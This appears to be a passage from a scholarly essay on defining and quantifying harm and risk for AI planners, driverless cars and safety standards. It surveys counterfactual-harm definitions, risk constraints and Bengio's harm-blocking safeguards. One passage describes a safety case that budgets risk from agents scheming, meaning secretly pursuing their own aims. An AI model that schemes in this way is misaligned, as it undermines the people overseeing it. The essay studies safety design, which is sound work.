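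The experiment was also a calculation on a fitted model, and nobody compared these doses in patients. It counted only the symptom score, so side effects were not treated as harms. The variation between patients came from the model's random effects. In a meta-analysis, these usually describe differences between trials, so reading them as differences between patients is an assumption. The experiment shows that a harm-averse planner can do the calculations and that they can change a realistic decision, but not that patients would be better off.

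### Comparing an outcome with a default level of wellbeing

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) replaces the default action with a default utility, a level of wellbeing below which a person counts as badly off. On their definition, an action harms someone if she ends up below that level and if taking that action instead of some alternative caused her to have this outcome instead of a better one.

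They use a technical sense of "caused", which we test by imagining the alternative action while holding some other facts as they actually were. In one of their examples, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. The simple counterfactual account implies that the heart attack did him no harm, because he would have died anyway. On their test, we remove the heart attack but hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him. Batman then lives, so the heart attack harmed him.

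In another example, a driverless car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds unless it changes course. Its designers assume that the driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take control, so it steers into the safety fence and injures Bob, though less badly than the crash would have. If the only alternative in the model is to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative was worse. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved round the obstacle. If we believe him and add this option to the model, the car strictly harmed him. Bob and the designers disagree about which options the car had, and the definition doesn't settle who is right.

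Target ends the night at any sensible default level, so on this definition Shooter didn't harm her either.

In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same three researchers measure the size of a harm as follows, where *d* is the default utility, *u* the utility of the actual outcome and *u′* the utility of the better outcome that an alternative would have caused:

harm = max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

If there are several alternatives, the harm is the largest result. When the planner doesn't know which situation it is in, it calculates the harm in each possible situation without using probabilities, then multiplies each harm by the probability of its situation and adds up the results.

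The two definitions give different figures for the two drugs. With survival as the default level, Beckers and colleagues find that the strong drug harms 20 per cent of patients, because it kills them, including those the disease would otherwise have killed. They find that the mild drug harms 16 per cent, because 20 per cent of patients die on it and four-fifths of those would have lived on the strong drug. Richens and colleagues object that a drug that works less well than another for some patients fails to benefit them rather than harming them.

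Beckers and his co-authors reply that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so minimising harm would favour no treatment over the strong drug. They are right, but the planner in *Counterfactual harm* doesn't minimise harm alone. It scores no treatment at 0.5 and the strong drug at 0.8 − 0.1λ, so it uses the strong drug when λ is below 3. With λ at 100, as in the dosing experiment, it would not use a drug that saves four patients for every one it kills.

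Richens and his co-authors have a stronger objection. An officer can swim out to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier is shot dead, as he would have been whatever the officer did. But the technical test lets us hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired. A rescue would then have worked, so the test implies that the officer harmed the soldier. This is the wrong answer, although holding facts fixed in this way gives the right one about Batman. No single rule about which facts to hold fixed seems to fit every case.

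### The same risk profile with different amounts of harm

In Roulette, the planner could calculate the expected harm from the risk profile alone, but only because Target was certain to be fine if Shooter stayed away. When the default action is itself risky, the risk profiles are not enough to determine the expected harm.

Suppose that half of the patients with a disease die without treatment, and half die with it. The treatment changes nobody's measured risk. It could have no effect on who lives, or it could save some patients and kill an equal number of others, as the table shows for a hundred patients.

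| | Live either way | Die either way | Treatment saves them | Treatment kills them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The treatment does nothing | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| The two outcomes are independent | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| The treatment reverses every outcome | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

A randomised trial can't distinguish these possibilities, because nobody can both take a treatment and not take it. It can only set limits on how many people the treatment kills. That number is at least the fall in survival, if there is one, and at most the number who would survive untreated or the number who die treated, whichever is smaller. In Gregg's case, Lord Nicholls's figure of 17 deaths in a hundred was therefore only the lower limit, and the delay could have killed as many as 42.

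More information about patients narrows the limits on how many the treatment kills. Suppose that half of the patients in the table carry a gene, that 90 per cent of carriers survive untreated and 10 per cent survive treated, and that these rates are reversed for everyone else. Overall survival is still 50 per cent either way. But these rates imply that the treatment kills between 80 and 90 per cent of carriers and at most 10 per cent of the others, or 40 to 50 of every 100 patients. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) develops this method for real trials and shows that at most four groups of patients are needed to reach the narrowest limits the data allow.

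Many AI systems may learn only risk profiles. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of how its environment responds to its actions, and that others can extract this model from the agent's choices. Such a model gives the probability of each next state after each action. With it, the system could report that a treatment leaves the risk of death at 50 per cent, but not whether the treatment killed anyone. A structural causal model can provide both, because its equations specify what would have happened to the same patient under each action. In a computer simulation, a programmer can check the answer by rerunning the case with the same random draws and a different action. Outside simulations, part of the model always rests on assumptions that no trial can test.

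Richens and his co-authors prove this as a theorem about planners. If a planner's objective scores only the circumstances, the action and the outcome, then under mild conditions there is some change in the environment after which the planner will choose a needlessly harmful action, meaning one that does more harm than an available alternative and no more good. The proof uses pairs of environments with identical statistics, in which the same action does more harm in one than in the other. The objective ranks the actions identically in both, so its ranking must be wrong in one of them.

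The theorem also limits the remedy, since a system that learns only from such statistics can't tell the two environments apart either. The paper suggests that the planner could then use the upper limit on harm in place of the unknown true figure. The planner would score the treatment in the table as though it killed 50 patients in 100, when it may have killed none. This cautious rule would block many harmless actions.

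Later work has mostly continued to treat harm as a matter of outcomes and looked for ways to handle this uncertainty. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two measures of harm for an action that is better on average than an alternative: its harm rate (the share of people who do worse under it) and its harm value (their average loss). *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) derives bounds on the harm that occurs through each causal path. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to an AI system's own internal causal model and asks how far an observer can infer it from the system's behaviour. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) treats harm as an unspecified event that either happens or doesn't, and proves bounds on its probability when the predictor is unsure which theory of the world is true.

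### Two guns

Some statisticians think this approach is a mistake. In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) imagine a player who must choose between a six-chamber revolver and a seven-chamber one, each with one cartridge. The seven-chamber gun is obviously better. But suppose the six-chamber gun is the status quo, and a decision rule gives a death caused by switching twice the weight of a death prevented by switching.

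If the two guns are independent, there are 42 equally likely combinations of chambers. In 6 of them the player would die with the six-chamber gun and live with the other, and in 5 the reverse is true. Switching scores (0.5 × 6 − 5) / 42, or −1/21, so under this rule the player should keep the six-chamber gun, even though it is more dangerous. The harm-averse score in *Counterfactual harm* also favors keeping it whenever λ is above 0.2, if the score's default is the six-chamber gun.

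Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest treating each gun's result as a chance instead of a fixed fact about the player. Switching guns then raises every player's probability of survival from 5/6 to 6/7. Because everyone gains, halving the value of gains can't reverse the decision. Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast this with two snakebite antidotes that fail in one person in six and one in seven, each because of a particular genetic condition. Switching antidotes kills the people whose condition makes only the second one fail, so giving extra weight to their deaths makes more sense.

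Gelman and Mikhaeil's proposal brings harm closer to risk. If a person's outcome is her probability of survival, then Shooter reduced Target's by a sixth whichever chamber held the cartridge, and a score based on that loss would closely resemble risk-harm. But they use the probabilities to rank decisions, and don't claim that a player who survives has lost anything.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend the original rule with the same numbers in another setting. A judge can release an arrested person or impose cash bail. Suppose five-sixths of those released, and six-sevenths of those on bail, are not arrested again before trial. If the outcomes are independent, bail prevents a new arrest for 14 per cent of people and causes one for 12 per cent. A judge might reasonably prefer to release people, because the state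 would have caused the harm to that 12 per cent. They also prove that such preferences are consistent if the decision-maker ranks whole sets of possible outcomes rather than only the outcomes that occur. They object to replacing outcomes with chances because there is more than one way to do it, and because it usually removes the extra weight on harm that the rule was meant to express.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, raise another problem, using an invented tuberculosis example. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, yet at least two-thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A planner that compares the options in pairs and counts who does worse could go round in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful if it lowers average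 utility, so that harm depends only on risk profiles. But the circle arises because the baseline changes with each comparison. A planner that uses one fixed default avoids it, because each option gets a single score.

Which definition a planner should use seems to depend on where the uncertainty comes from. Counting who would have lived makes sense when the uncertainty comes from hidden facts about particular people, as with the antidotes. When it comes from the spin of a cylinder, it is hard to see what the player gains from knowing that a different spin of a different gun would have killed him.

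### Three scores for one gamble

None of these papers compares a planner that counts only outcomes with one that also counts risk-harm, but the arithmetic is short. Suppose an action has a probability *p* of causing a person a loss *L*, and that the person would certainly lose nothing without the action. Suppose also that risk-harm, if it exists, equals *pL*, which is the rule Bowen calls crude.

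If only outcomes count, an action with probability *p* of causing a loss *L* has an expected harm of *pL*. If risk-harm adds to the loss, the person suffers *pL* for certain from the exposure and a further *L* with probability *p*, for an expected total of 2*pL*. If the loss absorbs the risk-harm, as Finkelstein holds, the person suffers *L* with probability *p* and *pL* otherwise, for an expected total of *pL* + (1 − *p*)*pL*, or *pL*(2 − *p*).

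All four gambles in the table have the same expected loss.

| Gamble | Outcomes only: pL | Risk-harm added: 2pL | Risk-harm absorbed: pL(2 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certain loss of 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| A 1 in 2 chance of losing 100 | 50 | 100 | 75 |
| A 1 in 10 chance of losing 500 | 50 | 100 | 95 |
| A 1 in 100 chance of losing 5,000 | 50 | 100 | 99.5 |

Adding risk-harm doubles every score, so it never changes which of two harmful actions is worse. It only gives harm more weight against benefit. A planner that did this would make the same choices as one with λ set to 1, whose designers need not believe in risk-harm.

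The planner's ranking of options does change if a loss, when it occurs, absorbs the risk-harm. The score of a certain loss stays the same, while the score of a very unlikely one nearly doubles. The planner would accept a certain loss of up to 75 to avoid a 50% chance of losing 100. Suppose each gamble also brings the person a certain benefit of 80. With the 50% chance of losing 100, the net result is +30 if only outcomes count, +5 if the loss absorbs the risk-harm, and −20 if the loss and the risk-harm are added together.

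Absorption has a less attractive effect when the planner is choosing whom to endanger. If death scores 100, an action certain to kill one person scores 100. An action that gives each of a hundred people a 1 per cent risk of death scores 199, though the expected number of deaths is one in both cases. The planner would therefore choose to kill one identified person rather than spread the risk. *Quantifying Harm* cites a long line of psychological research suggesting that people are particularly troubled by concentrating all the risk on one victim.

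The planner's choices wouldn't reveal that it counted risk-harm in this way. *Quantifying Harm* allows a planner to weight probabilities before multiplying them by harms, because people often ignore small risks or exaggerate them. For a single possible loss, a planner that counts only outcomes but replaces each probability *p* with *p*(2 − *p*) gives the same scores as one that absorbs risk-harm. An engineer would need to look at what a system records after the event to find out which concept it uses.

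### Near misses and compensation

Suppose a fleet of driverless cars passes cyclists 10,000 times, with a one in a thousand chance each time of an injury that scores 100. On average there are ten injuries, so if only outcomes count, the fleet's total harm is 1,000. If each pass also counts as a risk-harm of 0.1, the total is 2,000, or 1,999 if each injury absorbs the risk-harm of the pass that caused it. If the fleet is lucky and injures nobody, the outcome-only total is 0 and each of the others is 1,000.

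An engineer who counts only outcomes as harms can still record every near miss as evidence about what will happen next year, keeping the probabilities separate from the harms. This has a practical advantage if a better model later shows that the true chance was lower than she estimated, say one in ten thousand, because she would have to correct only the forecast. If she had counted risk as harm, she would also have to lower her figure for the harm the fleet did last year.

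The three concepts also differ on who should receive money. For the hundred workers who faced a 10 per cent risk of illness, the payments would be as follows.

| | Each of the 10 who fall ill | Each of the other 90 | Employer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | £100,000 | £0 | £1 million |
| Risk-harm added | £110,000 | £10,000 | £2 million |
| Risk-harm absorbed | £100,000 | £10,000 | £1.9 million |

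Adding risk-harm brings back the problem of the two electrocuted women, because payments for the same illness would vary with how large the risk was. If the harm of the illness already includes the risk-harm, all the extra money goes to people who stay well.

The choice also affects how much an employer would spend on prevention. If masks could remove the whole risk, an employer who had to pay only for illnesses would spend up to £1 million on them. An employer who also had to pay the healthy workers would spend up to £1.9 million, though the masks would prevent the same ten illnesses either way.

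## Limits on risk for one decision and for a billion

The employer deciding how much to spend on masks might instead set a limit of 1 per cent on each worker's risk of illness, whatever the masks cost. Unlike with a score, no benefit can make up for exceeding a limit. Engineers build limits like this into robots, cars and other machines that plan under uncertainty.

### Three kinds of limit

A planner without limits on risk only weighs expected penalties. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes a Google patent for a self-driving car that has stopped behind a truck and can't see the traffic light. If the car moves into the next lane to look, an oncoming vehicle might hit it. The patent gives that collision a penalty of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01 per cent, so its expected penalty is 2. Missing a planned right turn has a penalty of only 50, but it is certain,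 so its expected penalty is 50. The planner gives the missed turn 25 times as much weight as the possible collision.

Many designers would rather limit the danger separately. Let *C* be the total cost of the bad events in one run, such as a single trip. The designer can then choose among three rules:

- a cap on expected cost: the average of *C* over all possible runs must not exceed *d*
- a cap on probability: the probability that *C* exceeds *c* must not exceed *ε*
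- a cap on the worst tail: the average of *C* over the worst 1 per cent of runs (or some other fraction) must not exceed *b*

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists a cap on expected cost among the most popular ways to constrain machines that learn by trial and error, partly because the machines can calculate expected costs the same way they calculate expected rewards. But the cap does not limit the cost of any single run, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A machine with a cap of 1 may cause a cost of 100 in one run out of every hundred if the other runs cause none.

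A cap on expected cost can be set up to limit probability too. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a designer who wants a robot to have at most a probability *δ* of ever entering a dangerous state sets the costs so that their total equals the number of dangerous steps minus *δ*. If the average total is 0 or less, the expected number of dangerous steps is at most *δ*, and so is the probability of even one. But a robot can meet the cap on probability without meeting the cap on expected cost. A robot with a 0.5 per cent chance of entering a danger zone and staying there for ten steps meets a 1 per cent cap on probability, but its expected number of dangerous steps is 0.05, five times the limit.

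The tail measure, which engineers call conditional value at risk, reflects how bad the rare outcomes are. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses it to train robots to avoid collisions, because the average can be acceptable even when a few runs go very badly.

The three rules can each lead to a different choice. Suppose a car must get its passenger past a fallen tree, and death scores 100. If the car brakes hard, the seat belt will certainly bruise the passenger, which scores 0.5. Swerving onto the verge carries a 1 in 100 chance of a broken wrist, which scores 5. Driving through the gap at speed carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of death.

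| | Expected cost | Probability of any injury | Average of the worst 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |
| Swerve | 0.05 | 1% | 5 |
| Drive through the gap | 0.1 | 0.1% | 10 |

A cap of 0.07 on expected cost allows only the swerve, a cap of 0.5 per cent on the probability of injury allows only the gap, and a cap of 1 on the worst tail allows only braking. The options that a probability cap allows also depend on which event the designer chooses. If she instead caps the probability of death at 0.05 per cent, the car may brake or swerve but not use the gap.

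The disagreement also appears in more realistic cases. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes a car travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on a pavement. If it keeps its speed, the probability of hitting someone is 0.1 per cent. If it slows gently, some pedestrians will think it is giving way and step out, so the probability rises to 1 per cent, though the impact would be slower. The paper measures the severity of a collision by the square of the speed, which is 225 at full speed and 175 after slowing. The expected severity is 0.225 for keeping speed and 1.75 for slowing, and a probability cap of 0.1 per cent allows only keeping speed. But the average severity over the worst 0.1 per cent of cases is 225 for keeping speed and 175 for slowing, so slowing is better by that measure. The car could also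 remove the danger by braking to a halt or moving a metre sideways, but either would be worse for traffic, comfort or lane-keeping. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no choice is best under every measure.

### A car that shares out risk

None of the three rules specifies whose risk the planner is limiting. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that calculates a separate risk for every road user. It generates many possible paths for the car, and a neural network predicts where everyone else might go. For each path and person, the planner multiplies the probability of a collision by the likely harm, which is scored from 0 to 1. It estimates the harm from speed, mass, angle and point of impact, using American crash records, and ignores age and gender.

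The planner then applies a limit called the maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit and staying behind would not, the car stays behind. The car may exceed the limit only when every available path does, and the planner then considers only risk, not comfort or speed. Without this exception, the car would have no permitted action in such an emergency.

Among the permitted paths, the planner favors those with a low average risk, similar risks for everyone, and a less severe worst possible injury, however unlikely that injury is. It also gives somewhat less weight to the risk to people who created the danger. Equality can outweigh a lower average. Suppose one path gives two people a risk of 0.010 each, and another gives them 0.015 and 0.003. The second path has the lower average, 0.009, but the two risks differ by 0.012. If the average and the difference have equal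 weight, the planner chooses the first path, even though its expected harm is slightly higher.

Geisslinger and his co-authors compared this planner with a selfish one, which considered only the car's own risk, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They left out the principle about responsibility because the simulated traffic did not react to the car. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the risks to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were much lower with the ethical planner, while the car's own risks were similar. In the simulated accidents, however, pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm with either planner. The team attributes this to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of accidents. They leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk for society to decide.

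Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that this planner estimates every risk from the car's own point of view. A car overtaking in another driver's blind spot may know that the manoeuvre is safe, while the other driver does not know where the car will go. Their planner therefore also estimates how risky its path would look to every other road user. They compared it in 683 scenarios with a planner that used only the car's perspective. With their planner, the risk to the car was 7.5 to 8.7 per cent higher, and the risk to every other road user was 8.4 to 22.3 per cent lower. But the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and those drivers did not react to the car, so the figures may not hold in real traffic.

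### Blocking an action on a cautious estimate

Both planners rely on a single set of predictions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, proposes a safeguard for when it is uncertain which theory of the world is true. The safeguard blocks an action if a cautious but plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm.

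Suppose a system is considering an experimental treatment. It has a credence of 0.9 in a theory that gives the treatment a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm, and 0.1 in a theory that gives it a 20 per cent chance. The average is about 2.1 per cent, so a limit of 5 per cent would allow the treatment. The cautious method multiplies each theory's credence by its probability of harm, which gives 0.0009 and 0.02, and then uses the probability of harm from the theory with the larger product. That probability is 20 per cent, so the system blocks the treatment. The paper proves that, with enough independent data, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability, provided that the true theory was among the candidates from the start. A second method, which allows for data that depend on the system's own actions, takes the highest estimate from a set of credible theories.

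The researchers tested several versions on an artificial task in which an agent chooses among ten options up to 25 times. An option "explodes" and ends the run if its reward is too high, so seeking reward conflicts with safety. The strictest versions prevented nearly all explosions, but they blocked almost every action, so the agent earned little. Even a version that knew the true probabilities allowed many explosions when the limit was 10 per cent per action. If an agent took a 10 per cent risk 25 times, the chance of at least one explosion would be 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93 per cent.

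*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds a stricter test, which also blocks an action if harm is plausible on any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. In the latest version, from *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the system withholds an answer if giving it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm.

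Raising a probability from one in a million to two in a million doubles the odds, and so does raising it from 10 per cent to about 18 per cent. Because the rule uses log-odds, it treats these increases alike, though the second adds about 80,000 times as much expected harm. The rule is therefore strict about events that would otherwise almost never happen, which suits the catastrophes its designers have in mind. But with the same threshold, it might be too lenient about dangers that are already common.

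The comparison also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that cases where silence is risky need separate treatment. One such case would be a person asking whether their chest pain is an emergency.

### Written rules and safety standards

AI companies state their rules about harm in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is the company's final authority on how it wants its Claude models to behave. For most decisions about avoiding harm, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh the values at stake with nuanced judgement. The document also sets hard constraints, such as never giving significant help to a bioweapons attack.

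OpenAI's rules for its models have a similar structure. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including harm minimisation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. "Foreseeable" is close to Oberdiek's standard of what a reasonable person would expect on the evidence.

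Neither a firm boundary nor an instruction to weigh values sets a numerical probability. Whoever applies a boundary still has to decide how likely the harm must be, because a model often can't tell whether a question about a toxin comes from a student or a poisoner. If the slightest chance of helping a poisoner were enough to cross the boundary, the model would have to refuse much of what people ask about chemistry, just as McCarthy's right against every risk would forbid most of ordinary life. Difficult examples would help, but the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases.

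Safety engineers refer to risk directly. Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025), in *Risk of What?*, write that for decades system safety has meant reducing the risk of physical harm to people, property and the environment to an acceptable level. They want to add psychological harm, but not wider social harms, which they think current methods can't handle. A United Nations framework that Geisslinger et al. cite requires that automated vehicles "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk". In these phrases, harm is what might happen, and safety depends on how likely it is.

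Engineers sometimes set a numerical limit on acceptable risk and divide it among the possible causes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for AI agents at a company named RobotCorp. The safety case limits the probability of harm without human malice to 1 in 20,000. It allows 1 in 40,000 for mistakes and the same for scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues its own aims. The probability that either happens can't exceed the sum of the two, so meeting both limits guarantees that the total limit is met.

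### A billion small risks

Dividing a total in this way is much harder when the same system makes a very large number of decisions. Suppose each conversation with an AI model has a one in a million chance of causing someone a serious injury. A human adviser who had ten such conversations a day, 250 days a year for 40 years, would have 100,000 of them, and there would be about a 90 per cent chance that none led to an injury. If an AI model had a billion such conversations and the risks were independent, it would cause about 1,000 injuries, and almost certainly between 900 and 1,100.

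Almost everyone involved still faces only a pure risk, since about 999,999,000 of the conversations injure nobody. Most users will never learn of the danger. Yet the company knows when it releases the model that roughly 1,000 people will be injured, though not which ones. Similarly, a company that sells a billion toasters can expect some deaths, even though a man making toast can expect to hurt nobody.

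The prediction depends on the risks being independent. If the company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the model has a flaw causing two injuries per million conversations, and that it is otherwise harmless, the average risk is still one in a million, but a billion conversations will cause either about 2,000 injuries or none. Every copy of a model shares the same flaws, whereas human advisers make different mistakes. Even over a billion conversations, the company can be nearly certain of the outcome only if it already knows how often its model goes wrong.

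A limit on each conversation would therefore miss most of the problem. To keep the probability of even one injury in a billion conversations below 1 per cent, the company would need a risk of about one in a hundred billion per conversation, which it could hardly measure. Bengio and his co-authors note that, with their own method too, many individually acceptable answers could add up to a larger danger. They use one threshold for each answer and another for the whole deployment, and suggest dividing the total permitted risk among the answers, but leave the details to future work.

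The 1,000 injuries don't by themselves mean that the company should withdraw the model. If the same billion conversations prevented 5,000 injuries, for example by persuading people to see a doctor in time, withdrawing it would leave more people injured. Each user might also reasonably accept a one in a million risk for the benefits, as drivers do. But the 1,000 injured people could answer that the company chose a policy for all its users together. Their injuries result from that policy, and the company should have to show that the benefits justified them and that it couldn't easily have prevented them.

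### Comparing machines with human drivers

Driverless taxis already drive enough that people can count injuries instead of predicting them. Waymo, which runs them in American cities, publishes comparisons between its cars and human drivers. Suppose its cars have 18 injury crashes over a distance in which comparable human drivers would have had 100.

This way of judging risk compares crash frequencies with a baseline. It counts only crashes in which someone was hurt, so a near miss affects the result only if similar near misses sometimes cause injuries. The result also depends on which human drivers the baseline includes. Drunk drivers raise the human crash rate, for instance, so leaving them out would make Waymo's advantage smaller. Felix's heart attack raised the same problem of choosing a group, but here a regulator has a practical reason to choose the drivers whom the taxis would replace.

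The crash rates also don't show whether the 18 crashes injure people whom human drivers would have hurt anyway or people who would otherwise have been safe. Formal definitions of harm treat these cases differently. Someone in the second group still has a complaint despite the 82 per cent figure, even if the taxis are the better policy.

Waymo could count injury crashes because they are common enough to compare. Companies can't do this for the disasters that Bengio and his colleagues want to prevent, because nobody can run a dangerous AI system through enough catastrophes to find out how often they happen. A limit on those risks has to rely on credences, and a mistaken model could go uncorrected until it was too late.

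### Whether any of these rules needs risk to be a harm

A cap on expected cost fits the view that only bad outcomes are harms, because every cost comes from an event such as a crash. Since the cap adds costs across people, using it means accepting that a small risk to many can matter as much as a large risk to one. If expected cost is calculated separately for each person, it resembles McCarthy's measure of the burden of a risk. McCarthy thinks such a burden can infringe a person's right even when their life goes no worse.

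A cap on probability resembles a right against high risks. If the cap applies to each person separately, it has the fault Smith found in that right, since it would let a polluter expose a million people downstream to risks below the cap in order to spare one neighbour at a pond. If it limits the probability that anyone is hurt, it avoids that fault but would forbid almost any activity on a large enough scale. Neither version depends on the claim that people who escape harm have lost anything.

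The tail measure gives special weight to the worst outcomes, and a person can do the same while thinking that only outcomes are harms. An engineer could even get the same scores as a planner whose losses include the harm of risk itself, by imagining that each gamble is taken twice and planning for the worse result. She need not think that the gamble harms anyone who wins it.

Geisslinger's equality principle comes closest to requiring risk-harm, because it allows more expected harm in order to make the risks more equal. It may be hard to see how unequal risks harmed people who all got home safely, but people can care about fair chances without thinking that a chance is part of someone's wellbeing. When two patients need the only available kidney, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to the one who is the doctor's friend, though one patient goes without either way.

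The claim that risk is itself a harm is even less useful for choosing a policy at large scale. Over a billion conversations with independent risks, the harms of being put at risk would add up to about the same total as the injuries, so counting both would not help identify the more dangerous policy. The claim would still matter to the roughly 999,999,000 users who were not injured, because it implies that the company owes each of them something for the risk.

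## Whether an AI's concept of harm would move from outcomes to risks

Whether a company owes anything to users it never injured depends on what counts as harm, and an AI system might come to define harm differently than people do. Suppose a system first learns about harm from injuries, such as crashes and poisonings. Later versions make finer predictions and represent what might happen to a person as a set of probabilities. They might still apply the concept of harm to the injury, or come to apply it to the change in probabilities that precedes it.

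### Translating values into a new model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a general problem with changing an agent's model of the world. An agent's goals refer to the things and states in its model, which make up its ontology. If the agent replaces its model with a better one, its goals may no longer refer to anything. De Blanc's example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms, and it then has to work out what its goal means before it can plan.

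His solution is to build a map from the new model back to the old one. For each new state, the map gives the probability that it corresponds to each old state. The value of the new state is then the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities. An algorithm looks for the map that makes the two models agree as closely as possible about what each action will do and what the agent will observe.

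De Blanc tried this on a robot whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The robot's model of the corridor has four squares and is then replaced by one with five. The best map his program found in ten runs matches the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, and divides the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. With this map, the robot should still go to the right-hand end.

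In the case of harm, the old model would contain events and the new one probabilities. Suppose the old model had three states for Target, unhurt, wounded and killed, with harms of 0, 50 and 100. Just before Shooter pulls the trigger, the new model gives these states probabilities of 25/30, 1/30 and 4/30. If the map uses the same probabilities, this moment scores 15, the expected harm from the risk profile. After the click, the new state corresponds to "unhurt" with certainty and scores 0.

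De Blanc's method therefore cannot represent risk-harm. After the click, Target wakes up just as she would have if Shooter had stayed in her own room. Both situations lead to the same future, so the map matches them to the same old state.

De Blanc's work is only weak evidence about what real systems would do. He calls his method ad hoc, and it works only for models with a finite list of states and takes too much computation for large ones. It also assumes that a programmer assigned a value to each old state, whereas a language model picks up its concept of harm in training.

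The crisis is also milder for harm than for temperature. A model based on quantum physics may not include atoms, but a model that gives Target a 4 in 30 probability of dying must still represent her death. Because injuries remain in the model, the system can keep its old concept of harm unless something causes it to change.

### Four ways the concept could come out

The table shows what a system might record for Roulette under four different concepts of harm.

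| Concept | If the chamber is empty | If the gun kills Target | Forecast before the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm stays on outcomes | 0 | 100 | 15 |
| The system adds risk-harm | 15 | 115 | 30 |
| Change in risk replaces harm | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| The concept splits in two | harm 0, risk 15 | harm 100, risk 15 | harm 15, risk 15 |

Keeping an AI's concept of harm tied to outcomes requires the least change, since the system still values what it did before and uses probabilities only to forecast it. Developers can also check the system's record by counting injuries, without trusting its estimates. The drawback is that the quiet night leaves the same record as if Shooter had never come in, so any complaint Target has must rest on a concept other than harm.

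A better model can reveal losses that a cruder one missed, and this is the case for adding risk-harm. Doctors can now see damage in a worker's lungs years before he feels ill, and they count it as an injury. A system that tracks probabilities might similarly find that people lose something whenever they become less safe. The lung damage, though, is a change in the worker's body that may make him ill later. With a better model of revolvers, we would know more exactly how much danger Target was in, but we would still need Finkelstein's argument, or Lazar's, to conclude that the danger made her life worse.

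Another attraction of replacing harm with change in risk is that an agent controls only the probabilities. If two people play Shooter's game and only one gun fires, they have done the same thing, and they get the same score under a concept based on change in risk. The concept might suit a system whose job is to judge actions.

A risk-based concept of harm describes what happened to the victims poorly, though. The table assigns Target a harm of 15 whether she dies or sleeps soundly through the night. A treatment that kills as many patients as it saves would harm nobody, since it leaves everyone's risk unchanged. The concept is also unstable in a system that keeps learning. Once Target is dead, the probability of her death is 1, so an updated calculation of the change in risk gives 100. If the gun only clicks, the calculation gives 0. These are the same figures as for outcome harm. To get 15,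 the system must keep using the probability from when Shooter pulled the trigger, and its designers have to decide whose probability that is.

The case for this concept would be stronger if the model really contained no outcomes. Some physicists think that when a quantum process can go two ways, it goes both ways, in separate branches of reality. On that view, Beth's radioactive detector both clicks and stays silent, and the 5 per cent measures how much of reality contains a dead Adam. Harm might then seem to belong to the whole distribution, but Adam is unhurt in the other branches, and we can still ask whether the detector harmed him there.

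The concept could also split into one term for injuries and another for exposure to risk, much as physicists separated mass from weight. The law already separates attempted murder from murder. A system with both terms could report that Shooter endangered Target but did not harm her, which is close to the view that Shooter wronged Target without harming her. To choose an action, however, the system must also settle how much exposure counts. If exposure counts for nothing, the system chooses as though only outcomes mattered. If it counts as much as an equal amount of expected harm, the system chooses as though risk-harm were real.

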